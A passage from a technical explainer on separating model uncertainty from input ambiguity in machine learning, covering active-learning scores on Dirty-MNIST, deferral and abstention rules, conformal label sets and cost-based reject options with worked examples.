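After two rounds of five, the clear 9 is slightly more novel than the stroke, so the next query is a clear digit. If the pool held only these two kinds of image, strokes would settle at roughly a third of the training set. Density acquisition selects images of whatever kind is scarce in the labelled set, ambiguous or not, so it stops prioritising strokes once enough of them are labelled.

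Mukhoti and colleagues do not show whether this happened on Dirty-MNIST, because they report the accuracy for each training set size but not how many of the queried images were ambiguous. That count would be the most direct evidence for their explanation, and anyone repeating the experiment should record it.

The density model also had very little data. Even at 300 labels, each class has only about 30 examples for 512 features, so the score depends heavily on the constant used to make the covariance matrices invertible. With a small constant, the score mostly measures how far an image's features lie outside the directions in which the labelled examples vary. In practice, this comes close to querying the images least like those already labelled. Some of the method's success may therefore come from the variety of the images it queries, which other ways of spreading queries across the pool could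 also provide.

Mukhoti and colleagues label the axis of their results for the ambiguous pool "MNIST Test Accuracy", so they appear to have measured accuracy only on clean digits. This is reasonable, since accuracy on an image with two correct labels is partly luck. But it means more than 98% of the pool was of a kind that never appeared in the test, which favours any method that finds the clean digits. A post office whose mail was mostly hurried handwriting would care about errors that this test doesn't measure.

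Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues designed the pool to have this effect. In *DDU's Dirty-MNIST*, the notes to the released dataset, they explain that clean digits are deliberately scarce, which helps acquisition functions that can select them. They also advise taking the seed set and the validation set from the clean half. The figure of 300 excludes the validation labels, which also have to be collected.

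The results don't include a comparison with choosing queries at random, which is the standard baseline in active learning. Random selection would have found only about five clean digits in 280 queries. It might still have done well, because the typical ambiguous image is closer to an 86-to-14 split than to an even one, so most labels would have matched the more plausible digit. The experiment therefore shows that density beat entropy on this pool, but not that computing a score was better than choosing at random.

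Repeated images complicate the comparison further. Each ambiguous image appears ten times in the pool, with a label drawn separately each time. The released dataset also adds a little noise to each copy. A batch of five could therefore be five copies of one picture, with labels such as 4, 9, 9, 4 and 9. Mukhoti and colleagues recommend batches of at least ten for this reason, but the experiment used five.

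The most ambiguous images repeat even more. By Mukhoti and colleagues' counts, only 26 of the four million generated images had an entropy above 2.02 bits, yet the test half of the final set contains at least 156 such images, so the selection step must have picked some pictures several times. That step divides each band of entropy evenly between the two halves, so the training half should contain about as many. With ten labels per image, that is roughly 1,500 entries in the pool showing at most 26 different pictures. If the experiment used this version of the data, a network with accurate entropy could have used all 280 queries on those pictures. Softmax entropy may therefore have failed partly because it selected the same few pictures repeatedly, which would be a problem even if their labels were clear.

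### Later experiments

Steger and colleagues repeated the task with the same mix of clean and ambiguous digits, 20 starting labels and 5 queries per round, averaging the results over five runs. They chose queries by the mutual information of their last-layer ensembles, in which several heads share one trained network. This score beat softmax entropy and did about as well as the other methods that estimate epistemic uncertainty. The version without a repulsion term also worked, although it was worse at separating ambiguous digits from foreign images. The original finding is more credible now that a different team has reproduced it with a different score, but the questions about the pool remain open because the pool had the same design.

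A study from 2026 avoids the problem of estimating uncertainty by creating images for which it is known. Khorasani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Loss Curve*, trained normalizing flows, which are generative models that can calculate the exact probability density of any image. With one flow per class, Bayes' rule gives the true label probabilities p for every generated image. If a classifier predicts q, its epistemic error on the image is

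KL(p ‖ q) = Σ p(y) log₂ [p(y) / q(y)]

This is exactly the regret under the logarithmic loss. Khorasani and colleagues used it as an acquisition function on generated images in the style of ImageNet-64, a version of ImageNet with images 64 pixels wide. With the same number of labels, it improved accuracy 1.6 times as much as entropy did, and needed 47.8% fewer queries to reach the same intermediate performance. It also beat random selection.

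Khorasani and colleagues interpret the result as showing that entropy wasted its queries on ambiguous images, but another explanation fits at least as well. Their images are not very ambiguous. The average entropy of the true label probabilities is only about 0.14 bits, and the best possible classifier would be wrong 4% of the time. When an image has one correct label, the formula reduces to −log₂ q(correct label), which is the classifier's loss on that image. An acquisition function that uses this formula is in effect using the correct label before requesting it.

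Suppose a classifier gives a wrong label a probability of 0.9 and splits the rest evenly between the correct label and one other. The entropy is 0.57 bits, so selecting by entropy would probably miss the image. The exact score is 4.3 bits, which would put the image near the top of the ranking. Some of the 1.6-fold gain probably comes from confident mistakes like this, which no practical score can identify as reliably. Khorasani and colleagues describe the exact score as an upper bound on what uncertainty-based active learning can achieve, so the figures are better treated as a limit than as a forecast of what DDU or an ensemble would save.

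The same separation matters in regression, where the model predicts a number instead of a label. If a measurement is the true value f(x) plus noise, the variance of the model's prediction is the sum of two parts:

predictive variance = s²(x) + σ²(x)

Here s² is the model's uncertainty about f(x), expressed as a variance, and σ² is the variance of the noise. When the model's distribution over f(x) and the noise are both Gaussian, one new measurement at x reduces s² by s⁴ / (s² + σ²).

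| | Noisy region | Quiet region |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about f, s² | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Noise, σ² | 1 | 0.01 |
| Predictive variance | 1.01 | 0.26 |
| Reduction in s² from one measurement | 0.0001 | 0.24 |

An acquisition function based on predictive variance would choose the noisy region, where a measurement is worth less than a two-thousandth as much. Some models return only this variance, which is the sum of s² and the noise variance. A prior-fitted network, for example, is trained on many synthetic datasets so that it can make predictions for a new dataset without further training, and it ordinarily predicts the noisy measurement. If it instead predicts f and the noise separately, the acquisition function can use s² alone. The network can be trained to do this because the program that generates the synthetic data computes the noise-free value at every point.

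### What a query should maximise

Entropy, mutual information and density all describe the candidate image or the model's present state. What the builder wants is a model that makes fewer errors in use. *Expected error reduction*, which Nicholas Roy and Andrew McCallum proposed in 2001, scores a candidate x by that standard:

value(x) = E[risk(x*) | D] − Σ_y p(y | x) E[risk(x*) | D + (x, y)]

Here x* is an input the system will receive in use, and D + (x, y) is the training data with the new label added. The first term is the expected loss of the current model. The second is the expected loss after retraining, averaged over the labels the person might give. The builder does not know the label in advance, so the average weights each possible label by the probability the current model assigns to it.

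Risk is the sum of Bayes risk and regret, and a new label cannot change the Bayes risk. It cancels, which leaves

value(x) = average regret in use now − expected average regret in use after the query

The value of a query therefore automatically excludes ambiguity. The relevant regret also covers all the inputs the system will receive, not just the candidate.

Suppose the digit reader handles a million images a month and we know what effect each label would have. Labelling one example of the unfamiliar handwriting would halve the errors on that style. Labelling the shoe as a new, eleventh class would remove the errors on future shoes.

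| Candidate | Similar images per month | Errors now | Errors after one label | Errors prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried stroke | 50,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 | 0 |
| Unfamiliar handwriting | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| Shoe | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Ranking by predictive entropy could not separate the stroke from the handwriting, and ranking by novelty would put the shoe first. Of the three, only the handwriting is well worth labelling, because there are 10,000 more images like it.

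Calculating this value directly is rarely possible. For the Dirty-MNIST pool, it would mean retraining the network for each of 61,000 candidates and each of ten possible labels in all 56 rounds, or about 34 million times. The scores that need less computation are substitutes for this value, and each is good only to the extent that it agrees with the value itself.

### Irrelevant images in the pool

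The shoe is an example of a common problem. A messy pool, such as one scraped from the web or collected from a scanner, contains blank pages, upside-down envelopes and other images irrelevant to the task. A novelty score ranks these images first because they are unlike the training data, and a rare kind of junk can use up many queries before its novelty score falls. Dirty-MNIST could not reveal this weakness because its makers had filtered out images that did not look like digits.

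Mutual information has a similar weakness. It measures how much a label would tell the model about its parameters, including parameters that affect only irrelevant images. In 2023 Freddie Bickford Smith and colleagues proposed a prediction-oriented alternative, *expected predictive information gain* (EPIG):

EPIG(x) = E_x* [ I(y; y* | x, x*, D) ]

A candidate input can be scored by the mutual information between its label y and the label y* of an input from actual use, averaged over such inputs. If the model's probabilities are right, this score equals the expected reduction in logarithmic loss on those inputs from learning the candidate's label. It can be estimated without retraining by checking whether the members of an ensemble that disagree about the candidate also disagree, in the same pattern, about inputs from actual use.

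The four members of ensemble B gave the unfamiliar digit probabilities of 0.99, 0.99, 0.01 and 0.01 of being a 4. Suppose this digit is the candidate for labelling, and an input in use gets the same four probabilities in the same order. Learning the digit's label then shows which members to trust on the other input, and the information gain is 0.86 bits. If the other input's probabilities are instead 0.99, 0.01, 0.99 and 0.01, knowing which pair was right about the digit doesn't help predict the other input's label, and the gain is zero. The digit's ordinary mutual information is 0.92 bits in both cases.

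Bickford Smith and colleagues found that choosing inputs by EPIG led to better predictions than choosing them by mutual information on a range of datasets, including pools in which many of the digits were irrelevant to the task. EPIG needs a sample of inputs from actual use, which most deployed systems can provide because the inputs don't have to be labelled. It would suit the Dirty-MNIST task, where the pool includes ambiguous digits but the test digits are clean.

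EPIG requires several models or heads whose predictions can be compared. A builder who uses DDU can get part of the benefit by fitting a second density to recent unlabelled inputs and requesting labels only for images that are common among those inputs but rare in the training set. This would exclude the shoe and keep the unfamiliar handwriting. This rule of thumb doesn't account for whether the model already labels the unfamiliar images correctly.

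### When even the true regret is a poor guide

Paplhám and colleagues tested whether a perfect estimate of epistemic uncertainty would solve the problem with existing scores. They used images with several human labels each and queried those on which the model's regret was highest.

This did no better than choosing at random on most datasets in DCIC, a collection of such image sets, but it did better on APPA-REAL, the set of faces labelled by apparent age.

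The formula for expected error reduction suggests why. High regret on an image means that the model can learn from its label, but not that the label will reduce errors on other images. The images with the highest regret may be oddities, such as badly cropped photographs, whose labels are no help with other images. They may also resemble one another, so that the first label in a batch makes the rest redundant. Random selection avoids both problems because it picks each kind of image in proportion to how often it occurs.

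These results are hard to reconcile with those of Khorasani and colleagues, who also queried by true regret and beat random selection on ImageNet-64. The studies differ in the number of classes, how exactly the label probabilities were known and whether the images were real, and any of these could contribute to the disagreement. Real images with human labels are closer to what most builders will have, so the negative results deserve more weight. A random baseline is easy to run on a small part of the pool, and a builder should have one before adopting a more elaborate score.

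Keeping some ambiguous images in the queries is also useful, because the softmax layer learns how to spread its probabilities from examples whose labels conflict. Without such examples in the training set, the network has little basis for giving a hurried stroke probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5, and the ambiguity score that the system later relies on will be poor. Regression work in 2026 similarly found that a small share of noisy samples helped to calibrate the estimate of ambiguity. The Dirty-MNIST experiment scored its methods by accuracy on clean digits, which does not capture this benefit.

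A sensible labelling budget includes some images drawn at random from actual use, with part of these kept out of training. Queried images are chosen for being unusual or difficult, so a temperature fitted to them may be wrong for ordinary inputs. Adding them to the training set also biases the density model, because rare images become more common there than they are in use. After several rounds of queries, a low novelty score means that an input resembles something a person has labelled, even though such inputs may be rare in use.

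## Choosing the response that each score triggers

A deployed system has to do something with every input as it arrives, whether or not anyone labels that input later. Mukhoti and colleagues give a rule for DDU that sorts inputs using one threshold on each score:

1. If the feature density is low, treat the input as out-of-distribution and do not trust the prediction.
2. If the density is high and the softmax entropy is also high, treat the input as ambiguous.
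3. If the density is high and the entropy is low, answer.

The rule identifies the reason for doubt but doesn't specify a response. Later authors have proposed responses, but they disagree, mostly about ambiguous inputs.

### Why novelty comes first

Softmax entropy measures ambiguity only on inputs similar to the network's training data. On other inputs, it varies arbitrarily from one network to another. When Mukhoti and colleagues gave pictures of clothing to a network trained on digits, the entropy covered the same range for the clothing as for the digits.

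A rule that checked entropy first and answered whenever it was low would therefore label some shoes as a single digit and others as "4 or 9", both of which are wrong.

The order of the two tests matters only if they lead to different responses. *Towards Reliable Time Series Forecasting Under Future Uncertainty* (Feng, Lai and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that also checks novelty first. It rejects inputs whose compressed representations lie too far from the training data, then rejects any remaining input for which it expects large forecast errors. Both tests lead to rejection, so swapping them would change only the recorded reason. If novelty leads to a hand-off and ambiguity to something else, an input that fails both tests should get the hand-off, because a novel input's entropy is not evidence of ambiguity.

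### The case for handing over novel inputs and hedging on ambiguous ones

One way to complete DDU's rule is to hand novel inputs to a human and to abstain or hedge on ambiguous ones. The argument is that a human may know what the model has not learned but cannot settle a question that the input leaves open. For example, a clerk helping a digit classifier can recognise a shoe or read unfamiliar handwriting. But if the clerk sees only a hurried stroke that could be a 4 or a 9, the clerk has to guess just as the classifier does, and the hand-off wastes the clerk's time.

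Bakumenko, Masino and Hoelscher (2025) recommend something similar in *Before the Clinic*, a set of design principles for healthcare AI. They want a system to abstain when its epistemic uncertainty is high, for instance because its training data included few similar patients. When a case is ambiguous, they want the system to tell the clinician, who can then arrange further evaluation. They did not test these recommendations.

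A hedged output is often more useful than an abstention because it rules some labels out. The simplest way to build a label set is to add labels in order of decreasing probability until their total probability reaches a chosen level, such as 90%. For the hurried stroke, this gives "4 or 9". If the rest of the postcode is legible, a sorting program has two postcodes to look up instead of the ten it would have after an abstention, and perhaps only one of the two exists in the town on the envelope.

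Conformal prediction uses labelled data to set the cut-off so that the sets contain the correct label at a chosen average rate, such as 95%. The rate can vary between kinds of input. If a fifth of the inputs are hurried strokes, the sets could contain the correct label for 99% of the clear digits and only 79% of the strokes. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same source as the labelled data. No set of digits contains the correct label for a shoe, so label sets are a suitable response to ambiguity but not to novelty.

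The argument for this assignment assumes that humans know more than the model about novel inputs. This is true of shoes, but the first scan of an undescribed disease is new to the radiologist too. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) note that a system should defer only the cases the expert is likely to handle better. The argument also assumes that the human sees only what the model sees, but a clerk usually has the whole envelope, and a doctor can examine the patient.

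### Sending ambiguous inputs to human reviewers

*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic–Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (Mukherjee, Bailleux and colleagues, 2026) assigns the responses almost the other way round. Its main example is a system that classifies restaurant reviews as positive, neutral or negative. The system first predicts four *concepts* (the quality of the food, service, ambiance and noise level) and then derives the overall label from them.

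Five small prediction heads share one frozen language model, and the variance between their predictions serves as the epistemic score. This score measures disagreement, not novelty. A separate output provides the ambiguity score. It learns from the concepts that annotators marked "unknown". Splitting each score at its median gives four groups:

| Epistemic score | Ambiguity score | Accuracy | Response |
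|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | 78.8% | Answer automatically |
| High | Low | 56.6% | Collect more training data |
| Low | High | 85.7% | Send to human review |
| High | High | 65.3% | Abstain or escalate |

A typical review in the second row praises the lobster and criticizes the service. People find such reviews clear, so Mukherjee and colleagues expect more training examples to correct the model's errors. They send cases in the third row to humans because people may legitimately disagree about the answer, even when the model gives the majority's label.

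If human review is meant to prevent errors, the third row is the worst choice, because reviewing 100 of its inputs can correct at most about 14 errors, compared with 43 in the second row. Inputs in the second row need a hand-off to a human as well as a label query, because new training data helps only with later reviews.

One review in the third row is the single word "Disappointing." It is clearly negative, but nobody can tell whether the customer disliked the food or the noise. Annotators marked about half of all concepts "unknown", and reviews with high ambiguity scores averaged 4.2 words, compared with 12.1 for the rest. The ambiguity score had a correlation of 0.79 with how often annotators chose "unknown", while the best competing method reached 0.36. The score therefore seems to be a good measure of what a review leaves out, which is different from doubt about the overall label. The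 customer could supply the missing details, but a human who reads the same word could not.

Mukherjee and colleagues also replaced predicted concepts with the correct ones. Correcting the five concepts with the highest ambiguity scores raised accuracy by 18.7 percentage points, compared with 6.4 for the five with the highest epistemic scores. They conclude that human effort should go to ambiguous concepts. But they list only four concepts for the restaurant reviews, so correcting five would replace all of them under either score, and it is unclear what the experiment compared. The corrections also came from an answer key, which a reviewer would not have.

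Human review of ambiguous inputs is easier to justify when the question is one of judgement. For example, annotators may disagree about whether a comment is hateful, and no further fact would settle it. A moderator still has the authority to decide and can take responsibility for the decision, so the review is useful even if the model would usually have predicted the majority view.

### Returning a label set, or an abstention with its cause

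*Credal and Interval Deep Evidential Classifications* (Caprio, Manchingal and Cuzzolin, 2025) describes a classifier that hedges by default and abstains only when uncertainty is close to its maximum. Several networks each produce label probabilities, and the *credal set* consists of every weighted average of these predictions. The lowest entropy in the credal set measures ambiguity, the highest measures total uncertainty, and the difference between them is the epistemic uncertainty.

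The system abstains if total uncertainty is within a chosen margin of the largest possible entropy. It reports ambiguity as the cause if ambiguity makes up at least half of the total, and epistemic uncertainty otherwise. If total uncertainty is below that range, the system returns the smallest set of labels whose combined probability reaches a chosen threshold according to every network.

Caprio and colleagues give an example with five labels and three networks. The two most likely labels have a combined probability of 0.95, 0.80 and 0.80, so they do not form a 90% set, which must reach 0.90 in every network. Adding the third label raises the totals to 0.98, 0.90 and 0.95, so the system returns these three labels. Disagreement between networks therefore makes the set larger, as ambiguity does.

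A named cause is useful because different people can act on it. Epistemic uncertainty is a reason to call someone who knows the subject, and ambiguity is a reason to look for more information about the case. But the published algorithm can report the wrong cause. To save computation it replaces the total uncertainty with an upper bound, which is the highest entropy of any single network plus log₂ of the number of networks. With four networks that differ slightly from one another, the digit reader would get these results:

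| | Hurried stroke | Shoe |
|---|---|---|
| Each network's probabilities | About 50% each for 4 and 9 | About 10% for every digit |
| Ambiguity (lowest entropy) | 1 bit | 3.3 bits |
| Upper bound on total uncertainty | 3 bits | 5.3 bits |
| Ambiguity as a share of the bound | 33% | 62% |
| Cause reported after an abstention | Epistemic uncertainty | Ambiguity |

Both causes are the wrong way round. The system abstains on the stroke only if the margin is above about 0.3 bits. With a smaller margin, it returns "4 or 9". Each network computes probabilities from the training examples near the input, plus one imaginary example of every digit. No real examples are near the shoe, so only the imaginary ones count and every digit gets the same probability.

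Computing the highest entropy numerically is not difficult and would correct the result for the stroke. It would not help with the shoe, because the networks agree on it and each network's entropy is close to the maximum. Caprio and colleagues report that their epistemic score detects foreign images well, so real networks presumably disagree about many of them. A density check before the entropy calculation would also catch the foreign images they agree on.

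### Ambiguity depends on the information given

More training data cannot remove ambiguity, but more information about the input can. Hoarau, Destercke and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty through Multi-Modal Data Acquisition*, base a procedure on this difference:

1. Take the cheapest measurement of the case and compute a conformal label set. If the set contains one label, answer.
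2. Otherwise, compare the two kinds of uncertainty. If epistemic uncertainty is at least as large as ambiguity, have similar examples labelled and retrain the model.
3. If ambiguity is larger, take the next cheapest measurement of the same case and switch to a model that uses it.
4. Repeat until the set contains one label. If the measurements run out first, make no prediction.

The justification for the third step is a standard result about entropy. If y is the label, x₁ the first measurement and x₂ the second, then

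H(y | x₁) − H(y | x₁, x₂) = I(y; x₂ | x₁) ≥ 0

The left side is the average reduction in ambiguity from the second measurement. The right side is the information that this measurement adds about the label beyond what the first one gave. This information can be zero but not negative.

The result holds on average but not for every case. Suppose 10% of patients with a certain record have an infection, and a test is correct for 90% of infected and 90% of uninfected patients. The ambiguity is 0.47 bits before the test and 0.26 bits on average after it. But for the 18% of patients who test positive, the ambiguity rises to 1 bit, because only half of them are infected.

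Hoarau and colleagues applied the procedure to insects, with photographs as the cheapest measurement, followed by the place of capture and then DNA. A model using photographs and places was right for 59.0% of test insects after training on 20,000 examples, while one using DNA was right for 84.5% after training on only 1,000. Some of the gap may reflect a weak image model rather than ambiguous photographs, since a better model might find details that this one missed. The size of the gap still suggests that the DNA contained information that was hard or impossible to get from the photographs.

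The procedure accepted only 327 of 4,000 insects based on photographs and locations, and 89.9% of its answers for these were right. This is below the 95% target for the conformal sets, but that guarantee is an average over all inputs and does not apply specifically to those with a single label in the set.

They also used hospital records to predict which of eight diseases a patient had. The cheapest data were basic facts such as age, weight and blood pressure. Blood tests and then microbiological cultures added to these. The table gives the percentage of patients with each disease whom the model identified:

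| Disease | Basic record | With blood tests | With cultures as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| E. coli infection | 0% | 2% | 40% |
| End-stage renal disease | 1% | 65% | 64% |
| Hypertension | 21% | 30% | 27% |
| Hyperlipidemia | 77% | 66% | 67% |

Cultures helped greatly with the infection but hardly at all with the other three. Taking measurements in a fixed order of cost therefore wastes money on some patients, and it would be better to choose the measurement that gives the most information about the labels still in doubt. The fall for hyperlipidemia does not contradict the theory, which is about overall ambiguity under the true probabilities. With little information, the model probably gave this label to many patients who had something else.

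The procedure's second step is less practical than its third because it needs similar unlabelled examples, someone to label them and time to retrain the model before deciding the case. A hospital can order another test for today's patient, but it would normally pass an unfamiliar case to a specialist and retrain the model later.

Lin and colleagues find that the line between reducible and irreducible uncertainty is also blurred for agents that use software tools. When an unreliable tool returns noisy results, the noise looks irreducible at first, but the agent can reduce it by repeating the request or checking another source.

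### Who holds the missing information

Much of the disagreement between the rules disappears once a builder asks where the missing information could come from:

| Source of the missing information | Example | Response to the present case | Action for later cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who could label such inputs | Unfamiliar handwriting | Hand-off | Query, if similar inputs will recur |
| Another measurement | Stroke on a complete envelope | Take the measurement, or hand over to someone who can | Give the model the extra measurement |
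| The user | Instruction with two meanings | Clarifying question | Remember the answer, if it will apply again |
| Nobody | Stroke on a torn scrap | Hedged output or abstention | None |

The hand-off in the first row also depends on having someone available who knows more than the model. If the input is new to everyone, abstaining is safer than asking someone to guess.

The two scores can only do part of this sorting. Novelty helps to separate the first row from the others, but the ambiguity score cannot distinguish between the remaining three, because a 50:50 choice has an entropy of 1 bit whether the answer is on the envelope, in the user's mind or lost for good. The builder therefore has to work out in advance which measurements and people are available to the system for each kind of input.

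### Two cases under the competing rules

Suppose that a model rates a shadow on a chest X-ray as 60% likely to be a scar and 40% likely to be a tumour, and that the image closely resembles its training data. In a second case, an office worker tells a software agent to "send the sales report to Sam", and two of the firm's fifty employees have that name. The rules would respond as follows:

| Rule | X-ray | Instruction |
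|---|---|---|
| Hand over novelty, hedge on ambiguity | Report both probabilities | List both Sams |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Send to a radiologist | Send to a reviewer |
| Caprio and colleagues, with exact entropy | Abstain and report ambiguity | Return both Sams as a label set |
| Hoarau and colleagues | Order another scan | Look for clues in earlier messages |
| Lin and colleagues | Ask the doctor about the patient's history | Ask the user which Sam |

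The X-ray has an ambiguity of 0.97 bits. A CT scan that identified both scars and tumours correctly 90% of the time would reduce the ambiguity to 0.46 bits on average. Another measurement is therefore the best response, provided the scan is worth its cost and risk. Sending the image to a radiologist has the same result if the radiologist can order the scan. A radiologist who can only look at the same image again adds little, unless they can see something the model missed.

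With only two possible labels, hedging with the set "scar or tumour" rules nothing out, whereas the doctor can use the probabilities to judge how seriously to take the possibility of a tumour. Caprio and colleagues' rule also treats the two cases differently because they have different numbers of labels. An entropy of 0.97 bits is close to the maximum for two labels, but 1 bit is far below the 5.6 bits possible with fifty employees. If the builder uses their upper bound instead of the exact entropy, a classifier with two labels and at least two differing networks will abstain on every input and report epistemic uncertainty as the cause each time.

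Now suppose the shadow comes from a new type of implant and the feature density is low. The model's 60% and 40% no longer mean anything, and a radiologist who knows the implant should read the image. If the hospital expects to see more such implants, it should also have the image labelled for training.

Human review fails for the instruction for a different reason. A reviewer who has never spoken to the office worker would not know which Sam they mean. The label set is correct, but the agent cannot act on it because sending the report to both people would disclose it to the wrong one. Earlier messages may show which Sam is meant, for example if only one Sam works in sales. If they do not, only the office worker can clarify, and asking them one short question is better than abandoning the task.

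When several details are unclear, the agent has to choose what to ask. Lin and colleagues describe a method that picks the question q with the largest expected reduction in uncertainty about what the user wants:

gain(q) = H(intent | conversation) − E[H(intent | conversation, answer to q)]

This is the formula for the value of another measurement, with the user's answer in place of a test result. Asking "Which Sam?" gains 1 bit. If the report also exists in four equally likely file formats, asking about the format gains 2 bits, but the answer doesn't help if Sam can open all four. The calculation should therefore include only the parts of the user's intent that affect whether the task succeeds. The agent should ask only if the gain justifies the interruption.

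Clarifying questions help when a request is ambiguous, but not when the agent simply lacks knowledge. If the agent does not know Sam's email address, it should search the company directory before asking a user who may not know it either. An agent that relies on entropy alone can easily confuse the two situations. Lin and colleagues point out that a deployed language model is usually a single network, so there are no other ensemble members to compare it with, and the entropy split counts all of its uncertainty as ambiguity.

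In a method by Hou and colleagues (2024), the agent writes out several possible meanings of a request and answers each one more than once. If the answers differ between meanings but agree within each, the request is ambiguous and the agent should ask the user. If the answers vary even when the meaning is fixed, the agent lacks knowledge and should look up the missing information or hand the task over.

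## Deriving the rule from costs: two thresholds or one combined score

If a builder can assign a cost to each response, the system can estimate the average cost of each response to a given input and choose the one with the lowest, without needing a rule that matches responses to reasons for doubt. *One-Stage Top-k Learning-to-Defer* (2025) and *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) prove that this is the best policy for systems that can pass inputs to one of several experts. The calculation uses ambiguity and novelty together, so a builder can also use it to find out when each score can have its own threshold.

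### A single way to decline

The simplest system either answers or rejects, without distinguishing between abstaining and handing over. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023) derive the best rule for such a system in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*. They assume that a share π of inputs comes from a foreign source and the rest from the familiar one. Rejecting a familiar input costs ε₁, answering on a foreign input costs ε₂, and rejecting a foreign input costs ε₃.

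Let r(x) be the expected loss from answering on x if x is familiar. Let g(x) be the likelihood ratio, which is how common x is in the foreign source divided by how common it is in the familiar one. The system should reject x when

r(x) + (ε₂ − ε₃) · π/(1 − π) · g(x) > ε₁

To prove the rule, let p be the probability that x is foreign. Bayes' rule gives p/(1 − p) = π/(1 − π) · g(x). The expected cost of answering is (1 − p)r + pε₂, and that of rejecting is (1 − p)ε₁ + pε₃. Rejecting has the lower expected cost when the first expression exceeds the second, and dividing that inequality by 1 − p gives the rule. With no foreign inputs, the second term disappears, which leaves Chow's rule.

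Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023) independently arrived at the same rule in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*. They also proved that rejecting by the classifier's confidence alone can be arbitrarily bad.

Suppose that misclassifying a digit costs 1, classifying a non-digit as a digit also costs 1, rejecting a digit costs 0.2 and rejecting a non-digit costs nothing. The system should then reject an input when r + p/(1 − p) exceeds 0.2, where p is the probability that the input is not a digit and r is the probability of misclassifying it if it is one. Because the rule adds the two terms, the higher one is, the lower the other must be for the system to accept the input, whereas separate cut-offs keep each limit fixed.

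| Input | r | Odds of being foreign | Sum | Cost of answering | Cost of rejecting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untidy mark on ordinary paper | 0.15 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.158 | 0.198 |
| Neat mark on unusual paper | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.139 | 0.174 |
| Untidy mark on unusual paper | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.261 | 0.174 |

The system should answer on the first two marks and reject the third. No pair of separate cut-offs can do this. The third mark has the same r as the first and the same odds as the second, so any pair that accepts those two also accepts the third. If the three marks are equally common, the average loss is 7% higher with the best pair of cut-offs than with the combined score.

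Many builders cannot specify these costs but can set limits, such as accepting at least 70% of familiar inputs and at most 20% of unfamiliar ones. Franc and colleagues prove that the best rule still compares r plus a multiple of g with a threshold, and the limits determine both the multiple and the threshold.

They tested those two limits on synthetic data, with three overlapping classes on a line and a narrow cluster of foreign inputs making up a quarter of the total.

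| Score | Error rate on accepted familiar inputs |
|---|---|
| r plus a freely chosen multiple of g | 0.133 |
| r + 0.2g | 0.143 |
| g alone | 0.157 |
| r alone | Could not meet the limits |

None of these rules uses two separate cut-offs, so the figures show only that using both scores and tuning the weight helps. The case against separate cut-offs rests on the theorem.

In the 2023 paper, combining the two scores gave a small gain on real images. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the foreign one, the error rate on accepted images was 0.676% using the highest softmax probability, 0.665% using a novelty score based on nearest neighbours, and 0.652% using both. A weighted sum includes each single score as a special case, and the evaluation picks the best weight on the same images, so the sum could hardly have done worse than either score alone.

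A later test on ImageNet found a much larger gain. *SCOD* (Franc, Paplham and Prusa, 2024) estimated g by comparing the training images with an unlabelled sample in which half the images were foreign. Its measure gives equal weight to errors on accepted familiar images and to the share of foreign images accepted, averaged over all acceptance rates. Across five foreign datasets, the weighted sum scored between 4.2% and 7.4% (lower is better), compared with 9.4% to 17.5% for the highest softmax probability alone and 12.7% to 16.7% for the likelihood ratio alone. SIRC, an earlier method that multiplies the two scores instead of adding them, scored between 8.0% and 14.3% with the same estimates.

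Most of this gain came from the estimate of g. When Franc and colleagues replaced it with standard novelty scores, the weighted sum did much worse, sometimes worse than SIRC. The theorem shows how to combine the right two quantities, but it doesn't guarantee that adding any ambiguity score to any novelty score will work.

The same caution applies to r. When every wrong label costs the same, r is the probability of error, and *Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Open-Set Recognition* (2026) points out that entropy is then not the optimal score. For example, a 60:40 split between the digits 4 and 9 has an entropy of 0.97 bits and an error rate of 40%. If the model instead gives one digit a probability of 0.7 and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine, the entropy is 1.83 bits but the error rate is only 30%. Softmax entropy would therefore rank these two inputs in the wrong order. A builder who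 already has calibrated label probabilities can compute r directly as one minus the highest of them.

### When the expert shares the doubt

The rules so far count every error, including errors that no predictor could avoid. The *epistemic reject option* of Franc and Paplham counts only regret, the model's loss beyond that of the best possible predictor. If rejecting an input adds a loss of δ, the best policy by this measure is to reject when the expected regret exceeds δ.

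The two approaches give different results for the hurried stroke that 60% of people mean as a 4. A model that has learned these odds has no regret, so the epistemic reject option answers "4", even though that is wrong 40% of the time. Chow's rule rejects the stroke whenever the cost of a rejection is below 0.4.

Whether two thresholds or one combined score is right depends on who receives the rejected input. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral* (2025) suggests modelling the cost of a hand-off as a fixed amount plus a penalty when the expert is wrong. Let β be the fixed amount, and let a wrong label cost 1, whether it comes from the model or the expert. If A is the Bayes risk of the input and E is the model's regret, the model's own answer has an expected cost of A + E.

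An expert who always finds the right label costs only the fee β, so the system should hand over when A + E > β, which is Chow's rule. An expert who sees only the same stroke can do no better than the Bayes risk A, and so costs at least A + β. If the expert reaches that level, the system should hand over when E > β, which is the epistemic reject option.

Most experts fall somewhere between these extremes. A clerk with the whole envelope can settle some strokes and has to guess at others. If a share k of the ambiguity remains after the clerk has looked, the hand-off costs kA + β, and the system should hand over when

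(1 − k)A + E > β

Paplhám and colleagues reach a rule of the same form from a different starting point. They ask how to accept as many inputs as possible while keeping both the average risk and the average regret of the accepted inputs below set limits. Their theorem says that the system should reject when

(1 − λ)A + λE > τ

for some threshold τ and some weight λ between 1/2 and 1. Regret can never have less weight than ambiguity, because it counts towards both limits, whereas ambiguity counts only towards the limit on risk. If only the risk limit matters, λ is 1/2 and the rule thresholds total risk. If only the regret limit matters, λ is 1. The clerk's rule matches this with λ = 1/(2 − k), so a clerk who resolves half of the ambiguity corresponds to a weight of 2/3 on regret.

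The two ensembles from the start, which have the same total expected risk, show what the weight does.

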